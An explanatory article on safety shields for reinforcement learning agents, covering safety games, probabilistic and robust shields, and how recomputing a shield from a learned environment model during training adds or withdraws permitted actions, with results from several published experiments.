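# Recomputing Safety Shields as a Learned Environment Model Changes

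## What is a shield, and why is it recomputed during learning?

Shielding is a technique for keeping a reinforcement learning agent safe during and after learning. A program called a shield uses a model of the agent's environment to find actions that could lead to a safety violation, and blocks them. In many applications, nobody has an accurate model when training starts, so the software has to estimate one from the agent's experience. Each time the estimate changes, the shield computed from it goes out of date. Recomputation, also called resynthesis, means building a new shield from the updated model, and it may happen many times in one training run.

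In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the current state of its environment and picks an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Training proceeds in episodes, each running from a starting state until a reset. To find out which actions earn more reward, the agent has to try some whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and a few of those may be disastrous. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalizing bad outcomes cannot guarantee that the agent will never choose an unsafe action, even when it is only using what it has learned.

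The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In an example from Koenighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone flies north from one cell of a grid. With probability p it arrives in the next cell north, and with probability 1 − p a southwest wind pushes it diagonally into a building, whose cell is an unsafe state. Some safety requirements depend on earlier events, such as a rule that a valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens. Adding a little memory to the state allows these requirements to be expressed as unsafe states too.

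### Before or after the agent chooses

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the shield to reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing safety in other running systems. They described two arrangements, which later papers call pre-shielding and post-shielding. In pre-shielding, the shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. In post-shielding, the shield comes after the agent and replaces the action the agent has chosen only if that action is unsafe.

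The choice between pre-shielding and post-shielding matters mostly for engineering. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several popular algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, but it can disrupt learning unless the reward is credited to the action the agent carried out. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for converting either kind into the other, so for both, the permitted actions in a state can be defined as those the current shield allows there.

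A shield has to act well before an accident would happen. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield they computed forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close again, possibly with none flowing out.

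### The safety game

To rule out violations altogether, a shield can ignore the probabilities of outcomes and use only which outcomes are possible. This gives a two-player safety game on a graph, played between the controller and the environment. The controller picks an action, the environment picks one of the possible successor states, and the controller loses if the play ever visits an unsafe state.

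The safe region is the largest set Z of states that are not themselves unsafe and that each have an action whose possible successors all lie in Z. Game theorists call it the winning region. All other states form the losing region, from which the environment can force a violation. We can find Z by starting with every state that is not unsafe, removing any state that has no action guaranteed to stay within the remaining set, and repeating until there are no more states to remove. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the result as a greatest fixpoint. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) instead starts with the unsafe states and adds those from which the environment can force a visit to them in one step, then two, and so on. Both methods take time proportional to the size of the graph.

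A case small enough to do by hand is a robot on a row of three slippery tiles that ends in a drop.

| Tile | Action | Possible next position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait | 1 |
| 1 | go right | 2 |
| 2 | go left | 1, or 3 after a slip |
| 2 | go right | 3 |
| 3 | go left | 2, or the drop after a slip |
| 3 | go right | the drop |

The computation starts with Z = {1, 2, 3}. It removes tile 3 because both actions there can end in the drop. It then removes tile 2 because both actions there can end on tile 3, which is no longer in Z. Tile 1 stays because the robot can remain there by waiting, so the final set is Z = {1}. The shield permits an action only if all its possible successors lie in Z, so on tile 1 it permits waiting and blocks the step to the right, although the drop is still two tiles further on.

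That conclusion holds whether the robot slips half the time or once in a million steps. If the robot slips on 1% of its moves to the left, it has about a one in ten thousand chance of falling when it steps onto tile 2 and then heads straight back. That risk would be acceptable for many purposes, but a shield that forbids the step keeps the robot on tile 1 forever.

### Limiting the probability of a violation

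A probabilistic shield tolerates some risk. Write V(s) for the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state s. It equals 1 in an unsafe state. The risk of an action is then the average of V over the states it may lead to:

risk(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over all s′

In every state that is not unsafe, V(s) is the smallest of these risks. Each risk is calculated as if the agent will behave as safely as possible after that action. Many shields count violations only within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, because even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain over enough steps.

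One example will serve from now on. A robot makes repeated trips across a river. It may take a long road, which is safe, or a short bridge, which earns more reward but from which it falls with probability p at each crossing. Nobody knows p. The violation limit, the largest probability of a violation that the shield tolerates, is 5%. (A safety game would forbid the bridge for any p above zero.)

The most direct rule, the absolute limit, permits an action if its risk is at most the violation limit. With a 5% limit, the robot may use the bridge if p is 5% or less. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with a default limit of 5% and a horizon of 100 steps.

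Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, preferred a relative threshold. They argued that in states where every action carries a large risk, an action should be judged against the safest one. Their shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no more than the lowest risk available, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest. However, the rule is very strict when a risk-free action exists. The road has zero risk, so the shield blocks the bridge for every p above zero, unless δ is zero, in which case it blocks nothing.

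*TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) describes a shield-building tool that also offers a relative threshold, but it compares probabilities of staying safe. The tool blocks an action if its probability of staying safe is below λ times that of the safest action. The road's probability of staying safe is 1, so with λ = 0.95 the bridge is allowed as long as p is at most 5%. If the safest action carried a 20% risk, the same λ would allow actions with a risk of up to 24%. "Relative threshold" therefore refers to two different rules, and one can allow the same bridge that the other blocks.

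Under an absolute limit, the agent may by chance reach a state where every action's risk exceeds the limit. The shield then needs a fallback rule to determine what to permit. Brorholt and colleagues permit every action whose risk is within a margin κ of the lowest, by default one percentage point. If the available actions have risks of 8%, 8.5% and 12%, the agent may choose either of the first two. Koenighofer and colleagues also mention a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing. Either relative threshold always permits the safest action, so neither needs a fallback.

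### Risk adds up over an episode

None of these rules bounds the probability of a violation over a whole episode. Suppose p is 4%. The shield permits the bridge on every trip, because after each crossing the robot could still keep to the road. A robot that crosses 20 times falls with probability 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Koenighofer and colleagues accept this because shields that count past risks against the agent tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they penalise the agent for dangers it has already survived. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) also disregards past risk to keep the computation tractable.

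Heck and colleagues prove that, for any total limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that both enforces the limit and permits every policy that respects it. In their counterexample, the limit is 50%, and chance sends the agent to one of two states, each of which offers a fatal action. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state respects the limit, but a policy that takes it in both does not. The agent reaches only one of these states in any episode, so the shield cannot tell the two policies apart in time.

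*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does enforce a total limit. Its shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur in the rest of the episode. At each step, the expected budget afterwards must not exceed the budget before, with an unsafe state counted as 1. If the bridge has p = 4% and the budget is 5%, the first crossing uses 4 percentage points, and the budget left on the far side is (0.05 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 1%. That is too little for a second crossing, but the shield also allows random choices, so the robot may still cross with a probability of about one in four.

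The budget in a state can never be lower than the unavoidable risk there, meaning the lowest achievable probability of a violation from that state. To bound this risk, the shield uses a certificate that assigns a number β(s) to each state s. This number must be 1 in unsafe states, and in every other state some action must give an expected β of at most β(s) in the next state. These conditions can be checked one step at a time, without solving the whole model again, and if they hold, β(s) is an upper bound on the unavoidable risk from s.

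### When the probabilities are estimates

Everything so far assumes that T is known, but during learning it has to be estimated from counts. If the robot has fallen 4 times in 200 crossings, the obvious estimate of p is 2%, but that number alone doesn't show how little data it is based on. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show in experiments that shields built on such point estimates can violate the safety requirement they were meant to enforce.

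An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper bound. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) requires that each transition either does not exist or has a lower bound above zero, so the set of possible transitions is fixed and only their probabilities are uncertain. The uncertainty set for a given state and action contains the probabilities still considered possible.

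Galesloot and colleagues get their bounds from Hoeffding's inequality. After N trials of an action, the true probability of an outcome lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the estimate, except with a probability of at most δ. For 200 crossings and δ = 5%, the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so p lies between almost zero and 11.6%. To bring the upper bound down to 5% with the estimate still at 2%, the robot would need about 2,050 crossings and would fall about 41 times. A full model needs even more trials, because the permitted error has to be shared among all the transitions.

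A robust shield rates each action by the worst probabilities in the uncertainty set, and an optimistic shield by the best. After 200 crossings, the robust shield blocks the bridge and the optimistic one permits it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the robust case as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses the probabilities. The robust shield's guarantee carries over to the real environment. If the true probabilities lie in the uncertainty sets with 95% confidence, the shield's limit also holds with 95% confidence. An optimistic shield gives no such guarantee, but it lets the agent gather data about actions that may turn out to be fine.

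### The recomputation loop

Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shield once, before training, from a deliberately cautious model. Their guarantee covers only environments that behave as the model allows. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, gave two reasons for not leaving it there: the model may have been inaccurate from the start, or the environment may have changed since. One could let the agent explore first and build a good shield afterwards, but then, as Brorholt and colleagues object, nothing protects the agent while it collects the data. They therefore run learning, estimation and shielding together:

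1. The agent acts under the current shield.
2. The program counts how often each action in each state led to each successor.
3. From the counts it re-estimates the model, as single probabilities or as intervals.
4. It recomputes the shield from the new estimate.
5. The new shield replaces the old one, and the agent carries on.

The switch is the moment when a recomputed shield replaces the old one. Brorholt and colleagues' algorithm makes the switch between episodes, by default after every 1,000. Pranger and colleagues' traffic-light system replaces its shield at fixed time intervals during operation.

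The loop has two drawbacks. First, each shield affects the data used to compute the next one. With no recorded crossings, the interval for p runs from almost 0 to 1, so a robust shield blocks the bridge. If the robot then never crosses, it gathers no new data, and the bridge stays blocked even if it is sound. Second, the learner may lose its guarantee of convergence. Koenighofer and colleagues note that algorithms that converge to an optimal policy in an MDP still do so under a shield, provided that the shield's restrictions do not change over time. Recomputation breaks that condition because the agent faces in effect a different environment after the shield changes.

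An update can change the model in three ways. It can add a transition, as when the robot falls from a bridge that was solid in the model. It can remove a transition, as when a cautious model includes the road flooding and it turns out that the road cannot flood. Or it can revise a probability, such as raising p from 2% to 6%. A safety game contains no probabilities, so only additions and removals affect it. Brorholt and colleagues, and Galesloot and colleagues, assume for their shields that the graph of possible moves is known, so in their setting every update revises probabilities.

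Ruling a transition out is the hardest of these to justify from data, because no number of recorded dry days can prove to the robot that the road never floods. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), which learns the transitions themselves with no model given in advance, assumes that the system is deterministic once the agent and the environment have both chosen their actions. Under that assumption, a single observation is enough to show where a move leads, whereas in a random environment it only adds one to the count of times that outcome has occurred.

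## What happened when agents learned under recomputed shields?

Pranger and colleagues ran the whole recomputation loop in an early system for controlling traffic lights. They put a shield between a junction's signal controller and the lights. The controller issues a command, such as green for the north–south road, and the shield either passes it on or overrides it.

This shield is computed to minimize a long-run average cost. The cost is the difference between the longest queue on the north–south road and the longest on the east–west road, plus a fixed penalty for each override, which keeps the shield from intervening over small matters. No queue length counts as a violation, so the shield's guarantee is about average cost rather than avoiding unsafe states.

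The program is given the ways the queues can change from one moment to the next, and it learns how likely each change is. For every state and action, it keeps a count for each possible outcome (the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution). All counts start at 1. After each observation, the program multiplies the counts by a discount factor λ below 1, then adds 1 to the count for the outcome that occurred. An outcome's estimated probability is its count divided by the total for that state and action. In a worked example with 162 possible outcomes and λ = 0.9, a single observation raises the estimate for that outcome from about 0.6% to 1.3%.

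The discount λ makes older traffic count less in the estimate. The experiments used λ = 0.3, so the total weight of the observations settles near 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, and the latest observation accounts for 70% of it. Such an estimate never converges, but other values of λ made little difference to waiting times.

In the first experiment, one direction at a simulated crossing began to supply 65% of the cars after 500 seconds, but the controller kept giving each direction 20 seconds. After an initial 1,000 seconds, the program built a new shield every 500 seconds and deployed it immediately, while the lights were running. Total waiting time was orders of magnitude lower than with the unshielded controller. The results were similar at six junctions in a simulation of Helsinki, where a blocked highway sent cars onto smaller roads.

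Both experiments compared the recomputed shields with no shield, so they do not isolate the benefit of recomputing. The results do give some indirect evidence that recomputing helped. The first model treated every queue of three or more cars as a queue of three, and each rebuild raised this cap to the longest queue seen so far. Where overrides carried a high penalty, the shield began to help only after several rebuilds, once the cap was high enough to distinguish long queues from short ones.

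At the single crossing, nothing except the model was learning. Pranger and colleagues left controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning to future work.

### Learning which moves are possible

Two systems published in 2022 trained an agent under a changing shield, and both started without knowing which transitions exist. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* presents the one that assumes the environment is deterministic.

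The program stores the agent's experience as a tree, in which each branch is a sequence of actions and the environment's responses. A variant of RPNI (regular positive and negative inference) then merges nodes that appear to behave alike, which turns the tree into a compact model. Merging allows the shield to block some mistakes before the agent has made them. For example, if driving forward from one position led to a crash, the shield also blocks driving forward from any position merged with it.

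Ordinary RPNI merges two nodes unless the data contradict the merger. Early in training there is too little data to rule out many mergers, so the algorithm would merge harmless situations with dangerous ones, and the shield would block actions the agent needs to try. The researchers therefore allowed two nodes to merge only if the same sequence of moves and responses, longer than a set threshold, had followed both. The threshold is higher when episodes have been short, as they often are at the start of training.

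If the agent has never tried an action in some state, the model has no transition for it. The usual shield construction would block the action, because nothing in the model shows that the agent can stay safe afterwards. Dynamic shielding instead adds a transition to an extra state that counts as safe, so the agent may try the action. If the model later shows that even one response to it leads to a violation, the shield blocks the action.

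The researchers proved that the shield prevents all violations once the learned model covers everything the real system can do. They argue that training achieves this coverage in the limit, provided that the agent eventually explores all available actions and its episodes are long enough to reach every state. Until then, the guarantee does not apply. They say the shield is continuously reconstructed during training but don't specify how often.

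Agents trained on seven tasks, 30 times each with dynamic shielding, with no shield, and with safe padding, an earlier method that blocks actions bringing the agent too close to danger. The table gives the average number of training episodes with an undesired event, such as hitting a wall or emptying the tank.

| Task | No shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 |
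| Two robots on a grid | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 |
| Cliff walk | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 |
| Taxi | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 |
| Self-driving car | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 |
| Sidewalk robot | 374 | 428 | 273 |
| Car racing | 180 | 141 | 42 |

Dynamic shielding had the fewest undesired events on every task, with reductions compared with no shield ranging from 12% for the self-driving car to over 99% for the taxi. The sidewalk result is weak because the counts varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. The raw counts also slightly overstate the shield's benefit. Every run had a fixed number of steps, and shielded episodes tend to last longer because fewer end in failure, so shielded runs have fewer episodes in which something can go wrong. The pattern was similar when the researchers plotted undesired events against the number of episodes.

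Controllers trained with recomputed shields mostly did as well as those trained without a shield, or better. The taxi completed all its test episodes without an undesired event, compared with 57% after unshielded training. The grid robot did worse with shielded training, at 73% compared with 80%. The researchers think merging probably blocked some useful exploration there as well as harmful exploration.

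These tasks suited the method because the researchers had removed all randomness except what the shield could observe as a move by the environment. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues allowed ordinary randomness in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022). They used IOALERGIA, an algorithm that also builds a tree and merges nodes, but counts how often each outcome followed each action. It merges two nodes if statistical tests find no significant difference in what came after them, then turns the counts into probabilities to produce an MDP.

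The experiments used 24 grid worlds. The agent had to reach a goal without falling into a pit, and on slippery tiles it might move in a direction it had not chosen. The model behind the shield recorded only the terrain under the agent and which of the four neighbouring tiles were pits. Because it contained no coordinates, experience from one part of the world could improve the shield in another part that looked the same.

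Each run consisted of 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes. In the first round, the shield permitted everything. After each round, the program learned a new model from all the data so far and replaced the shield. The new shield looked two steps ahead and blocked any action whose probability of staying safe was less than 95% of the best available action's. The agent chose only among permitted actions, even when it explored at random.

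During training, the model assumes that an untested action leaves the agent where it is, so the shield lets the agent try it. If the shield blocked every untested action, the agent could never find out what those actions do. For the shield that stays in place after training, Tappler and colleagues proposed a final model in which every action that is still untested leads to a violation, so the shield blocks it. By then the agent has no more exploring to do, and there is no evidence that the action is safe.

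The researchers repeated each experiment 30 times. The benefit of the shield depended on the layout of the world:

- **Zigzag worlds** have pits along the direct route. In the three smallest, the shield made almost no difference. From the fourth size upwards, shielded agents did better on average. In the fourth world they began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still could not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes.
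- **Wall worlds** gave a similar picture, with hardly any difference in the three smallest and better results for shielded agents in the larger ones.
- **Shortcut worlds** showed hardly any difference at any size, either in reward or in falls. The pits there are further from the best paths, and the agents found safe routes by themselves.

A fall ends the episode, so in a large zigzag world with a distant goal, an agent that keeps falling seldom reaches a reward and has little to learn from. The shield helped there by keeping the agent going long enough to find the goal, but it did not do so reliably. Results varied more between shielded runs than between unshielded ones, and in the largest zigzag world some shielded agents were still falling often at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that the learned models sometimes lacked safety-relevant information.

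### Learning the probabilities on a known graph

Some recent systems adapt a shield without recomputing it from a model during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2025) used a contrastive autoencoder, a type of neural network, as a post-shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute their shield from a learned model, but they collect the data before training the agent.

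In 2026, Brorholt and colleagues published the most thorough test of the same loop among the systems described here. Their program starts with more information than the two 2022 systems, since it is given the possible transitions and has to estimate only their probabilities. Every episode begins at the starting state, so the program cannot place the agent directly in another state to gather data there, and any violation on the way is real.

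They compared three ways of estimating the probabilities:

- **MAP** (maximum a posteriori) gives a single number for each probability. With the setting they used, it amounts to adding nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome to the real counts.
- **PAC** (probably approximately correct) gives intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality. The permitted 10% chance of error is shared among all the uncertain transitions in the model.
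- **LUI** (linearly updating intervals) starts with a wide interval and moves both ends towards the observed frequency. The starting interval counts for as much as 5 to 10 observations, with the lower figure used if the data contradict it.

All three approach the true probabilities if the agent tries everything often enough, but only PAC gives a statistical guarantee from a limited amount of data. This guarantee has a drawback, and the example of the robot at the river shows how large it is. Suppose the bridge is the only uncertain part of the model, the LUI interval starts as 0 to 1, and the robot falls on 2% of its crossings.

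| Estimator | Risk used by the shield after 4 falls in 200 crossings | Crossings needed before a 5% limit permits the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 6.0% | about 270 |
| LUI, robust | 6.7% | about 320 |
| PAC, robust | 11.6% | about 2,050 |

If the model had 1,000 uncertain transitions instead of two, robust PAC would need about 5,500 crossings. The optimistic versions of LUI and PAC use the lower end of the interval and would permit the bridge from the first day.

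Brorholt and colleagues trained agents in five simulated environments, under 21 configurations with 100 runs each. They compared the recomputed shields with no shield and with a shield computed from the true model. The unshielded agent also received a penalty for each violation. By default, the recomputed shield was robust and used LUI intervals, with a limit of 5% over the next 100 steps. The program rebuilt it every 1,000 episodes. The table shows how the final policies performed with these defaults.

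| Environment | States | Danger | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | a passing plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | slipping towards a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | slipping into a hole | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | slipping on the more rewarding of two roads | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | falling into a gravity well near the checkpoints | 8.27 | 3.9% |

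The shield made the most difference in the last two environments. At the crossroads, the unshielded agent learned to take the dangerous road. It earned a reward of 9.57 and had a violation in 40.1% of episodes. In the gravity environment, the unshielded agent earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. The more frequent rewards outweighed the penalty for violations.

Not knowing the true model also reduced reward in the gravity environment. With a shield built from the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. With the recomputed shield, it was about as safe but earned less than half the reward. With a robust PAC shield, it had no violations, but its average reward was −2.56 because the penalties for its steps exceeded the rewards it collected.

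In most environments, agents training under the recomputed shield committed about as many violations as those under the shield built from the true model. This is the study's best evidence for recomputing, because the program had to learn the probabilities while the agent was already at risk. Most of the model's improvement came with the first update, and after one or two updates the shields could usually find an action that met the 5% limit. The exceptions were robust PAC, which sometimes had too little data, and the aircraft environment, where the other plane's random movements take longer to learn.

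The shield's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, had a large effect in some environments. At the crossroads, with a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road. In the gravity environment, lengthening the horizon from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

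### The drop after the first update

In the antlion, sinkhole and gravity environments, the agent's reward fell when the program first replaced the shield, after 1,000 episodes, as Brorholt and colleagues had expected. Before this update there are no data, so under a robust estimate every action looks too dangerous, and the shield mostly relies on its fallback rule, which permits the actions closest in risk to the safest one. If all the estimated risks are near 100%, this rule may permit almost every action. The first estimate based on data then produces a very different shield, and some of what the agent learned under the old one no longer applies.

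The reward dropped after the switch to the new shield but recovered as the agent adapted, and later updates changed the shield less. A designer who judged the new shield by its first few hundred episodes could mistake the drop for a lasting loss.

### When caution led to the riskier route

In the aircraft environment, both robust shields led to violations in more episodes than at least one of the alternatives, even though a robust shield assumes the worst about anything uncertain. The final policies had a violation in 8.3% of episodes with robust LUI and 8.2% with robust PAC, compared with 5.2% for at least one of the other three options (MAP and the two optimistic shields).

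Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to uneven data. The worst-case risk of an action depends on how dangerous it is and on how rarely the agent has tried it. Suppose a familiar route has a true risk of 8% and an upper bound of 10%, while a better route has a true risk of 4% but an upper bound of 40% because the agent has little data on it. Neither upper bound meets the 5% limit, so the fallback rule applies and permits only the familiar route. The agent then gathers more data on that route, its interval narrows further, and the better route stays blocked. In the aircraft environment, the shield relied mostly on the fallback, which is also why a 5% limit did not keep the violation rate below 5%.

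An optimistic shield would allow the lesser-known route until the agent gathered evidence against it, though the agent would also try routes that turn out to be worse.

A shield also held the agent back in the antlion environment. Maps of where the agent went show that it reached the goal along a few narrow paths under the robust LUI and PAC shields, but hardly left the area around the start under the MAP shield. The nine imaginary observations per outcome may be part of the reason, since they make a slip towards the predator look likely wherever the agent has not been. The researchers did not test other settings.

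### Exploring outside the shield

To keep a cautious shield from restricting the agent permanently, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore it some of the time. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of picking at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. At the river, the robot therefore takes the bridge on 2.5% of its trips even while the shield blocks it. The roughly 320 crossings that robust LUI needs would then take nearly 13,000 trips, and the robot would fall about six times, but the shield would eventually allow the bridge.

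This also means that the shield cannot guarantee safety during training, however good the model is, because a random step may lead straight to a violation. In the aircraft environment, where episodes last at most 20 steps, about 64% of full-length episodes contain at least one random step. A 100-step episode almost certainly contains one. The rates of unsafe episodes above describe the final policy, which follows the shield.

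The researchers also tried restricting random steps to the permitted actions. Once the shield had found one acceptable route, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions. This wasn't a problem in some environments, because the first route was good enough. In the antlion and gravity environments, it kept the agent from finding better routes. The comparison measured final policies, not how many violations during training came from the random steps.

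The two 2022 systems avoid the lock-in by treating untested actions as harmless, so they can keep all exploration inside the shield. This is no safer for the agent, which may still walk into a pit the first time it tries an action, because the risk now comes from the model's assumption instead of the exploration rule. For later work, Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it gradually, and steering the random steps towards states and actions with little data.

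## Why are actions withdrawn as well as added?

An ordinary recomputation of the shield can withdraw an action that the agent has used for thousands of episodes, and sometimes it withdraws one that has just become safer. This can happen even though the program's data only accumulate during training. Under some conditions, however, each new shield permits everything the last one did, plus a few more actions.

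### When the permitted actions can only grow

In a safety game, ruling out one of the environment's transitions can enlarge the safe region but never shrink it, while adding one can shrink the region but never enlarge it.

Let Z be the safe region before the update. Every state in Z has an action whose possible successors all lie in Z. Ruling out a transition removes a possible successor from one action and adds none, so every action that kept the agent in Z still does, provided that each action still leads somewhere. The new safe region is the largest set in which every state has an action that keeps the agent in the set. It therefore contains all of Z, and the actions that kept the agent in Z are still permitted. By the same argument in reverse, adding a transition can only shrink the safe region and withdraw actions, or leave them unchanged.

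In the example of the robot on three slippery tiles, a single transition affects which actions the shield permits on two tiles. The robot's safe region was tile 1 alone. If the robot could not slip on tile 2, going left from there would always lead to tile 1, so tile 2 would be safe too. The shield would then also permit going left on tile 2 and going right on tile 1. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) applies the same idea to games that the controller cannot win, by looking for environment moves that would let the controller win if they were ruled out.

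There is a similar result for probabilities. If every uncertainty set after an update lies inside the one before it, the worst-case probability of staying safe rises or stays equal in every state. For a fixed policy, this worst case is the minimum over all the models in the uncertainty set, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it. Taking models away cannot lower a minimum. Since no policy's worst case gets worse, neither does that of the best policy:

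max over policies, min over the new set ≥ max over policies, min over the old set

As long as each new set of models is contained in the previous one, a robust shield with an absolute limit never withdraws an action that met the limit. An optimistic shield can withdraw such actions but can't add new ones, because it uses the lowest risk that any model in the set gives, and this can only rise as models are removed. If the true risk of crossing the bridge is 8%, an optimistic shield permits crossing at first and stops permitting it once the lower bound on the risk passes 5%.

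*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (Sağlam, Nazeri et al., 2025) proves that the safe region only grows in a system that learns from measurements. The proof assumes known bounds on the noise and on how much the outcome can change when the starting point changes. Suppose the noise is at most 0.1 metres either way, and moving a car's starting point by some distance moves its end point by at most the same distance. If the car drives from 2.0 to 3.0 metres, then from 2.3 metres it would end up, noise aside, between 2.6 and 3.4. A second drive, from 2.5 to 3.4 metres, gives a range of 3.1 to 3.7 for a start at 2.3. The end point must lie in both ranges, so it is between 3.1 and 3.4.

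Another measurement may narrow that range but cannot widen it, so the set of places the car might reach never grows, and the region from which the controller can win never shrinks. Their algorithm uses this to avoid solving the game from scratch. To win, the controller must keep returning to a goal as well as avoid obstacles. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a train's shield also becomes more permissive as repeated measurements of acceleration narrow the estimates of an unknown disturbance.

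### How new data lead to withdrawals

Many learned models lack such bounds, and the simplest cause of a withdrawal is then an observed transition that the model did not contain. Suppose the model contains no slip on tile 2, and the robot slips there. The update adds this transition, the safe region shrinks back to tile 1, and the shield withdraws the step to the right on tile 1, although nothing new has happened on that tile. If the robot then slides from tile 1 to tile 2 while waiting, waiting on tile 1 also becomes unsafe and the safe region is empty.

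Dynamic shielding depends on such surprises, because the first accident often leads it to block an action. Brorholt and colleagues rule out this cause by assuming the graph is known, but their probabilities can still change.

A point estimate of risk can cross the violation limit by chance. If the robot has fallen once in 40 crossings, the estimated risk is 2.5%, and a shield with a 5% limit permits the bridge. If it falls three times in the next 20 crossings, the estimate rises to 4 in 60, or 6.7%, and the shield withdraws the bridge. The true risk may still be within the limit. If it is 4%, the robot will fall three or more times in 20 crossings about 4% of the time. In a model with hundreds of actions near the limit, some will have such a run.

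A mistaken withdrawal also tends to last longer than a mistaken permission. To bring the estimate back to 5%, the robot needs 20 more crossings without a fall. If it crosses a blocked bridge only on the 2.5% of trips when it picks the bridge at random, this takes about 800 trips. If the shield wrongly permits the bridge, the robot keeps crossing it and quickly collects the data that would correct the estimate.

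Intervals can also move across the limit. Brorholt and colleagues used LUI intervals, which come from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022). If all the newly observed frequencies lie inside their intervals, both ends of each interval move inwards. If a frequency lies outside its interval, which Suilen and colleagues call a prior-data conflict, the new interval may extend beyond the old one.

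Suppose the robot's interval for falling starts at 0 to 1, with a weight of 5 to 10 observations:

| New data | Interval after the update | Robust shield, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 falls in 400 crossings | 2.0% to 4.4% | permits the bridge |
| 12 falls in the next 100 | 3.9% to 5.9% | withdraws it |

The second interval is narrower than the first, so uncertainty has fallen, yet the worst case has risen. Suilen and colleagues note that a conflict can also make an interval wider. They chose this behaviour deliberately, because an interval that has missed the true probability can be corrected only if it can move outside its old bounds. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality can also stop being nested, because their centre moves with the data. One remedy is to intersect each new interval with the earlier ones.

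### When the environment changes

Some withdrawals are correct because the environment has become more dangerous. A bridge can rot, for example, and the flow of cars shifted during Pranger and colleagues' traffic experiments. When the risk rises, old data delay the withdrawal. Suppose the robot has fallen 20 times in 1,000 crossings when the risk jumps from 2% to 10%. If every observation counts equally, the estimated risk reaches 5% only after about 600 more crossings and 60 more falls. If the program gives the old data the weight of just 100 crossings, the estimate reaches 5% after about 60 more crossings and 6 more falls.

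Suilen and colleagues cap the weight of old data in this way. They tested the cap on a chain of 30 states, where each action either moves the agent one state forward or sends it back to the start. One action moves it forward 95% of the time, another 5%, and a third 50%. At various points between 100 and 100,000 runs, the researchers swapped the first two probabilities, so the agent had to switch to the opposite action. Of the methods they compared, only LUI found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. They left out the Hoeffding intervals, whose guarantee assumes the probabilities never change.

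These experiments computed policies, but the same trade-off applies to shields. A low cap lets the program withdraw a newly dangerous action sooner, but it also gives each unlucky run more weight, so the program withdraws more actions that are still acceptable.

### When the states themselves change

The monotonicity results compare two models with the same states, but the two 2022 systems that learn an automaton from experience rebuild the states from the data. The risk computed for a situation can therefore change only because the program has grouped it with different situations.

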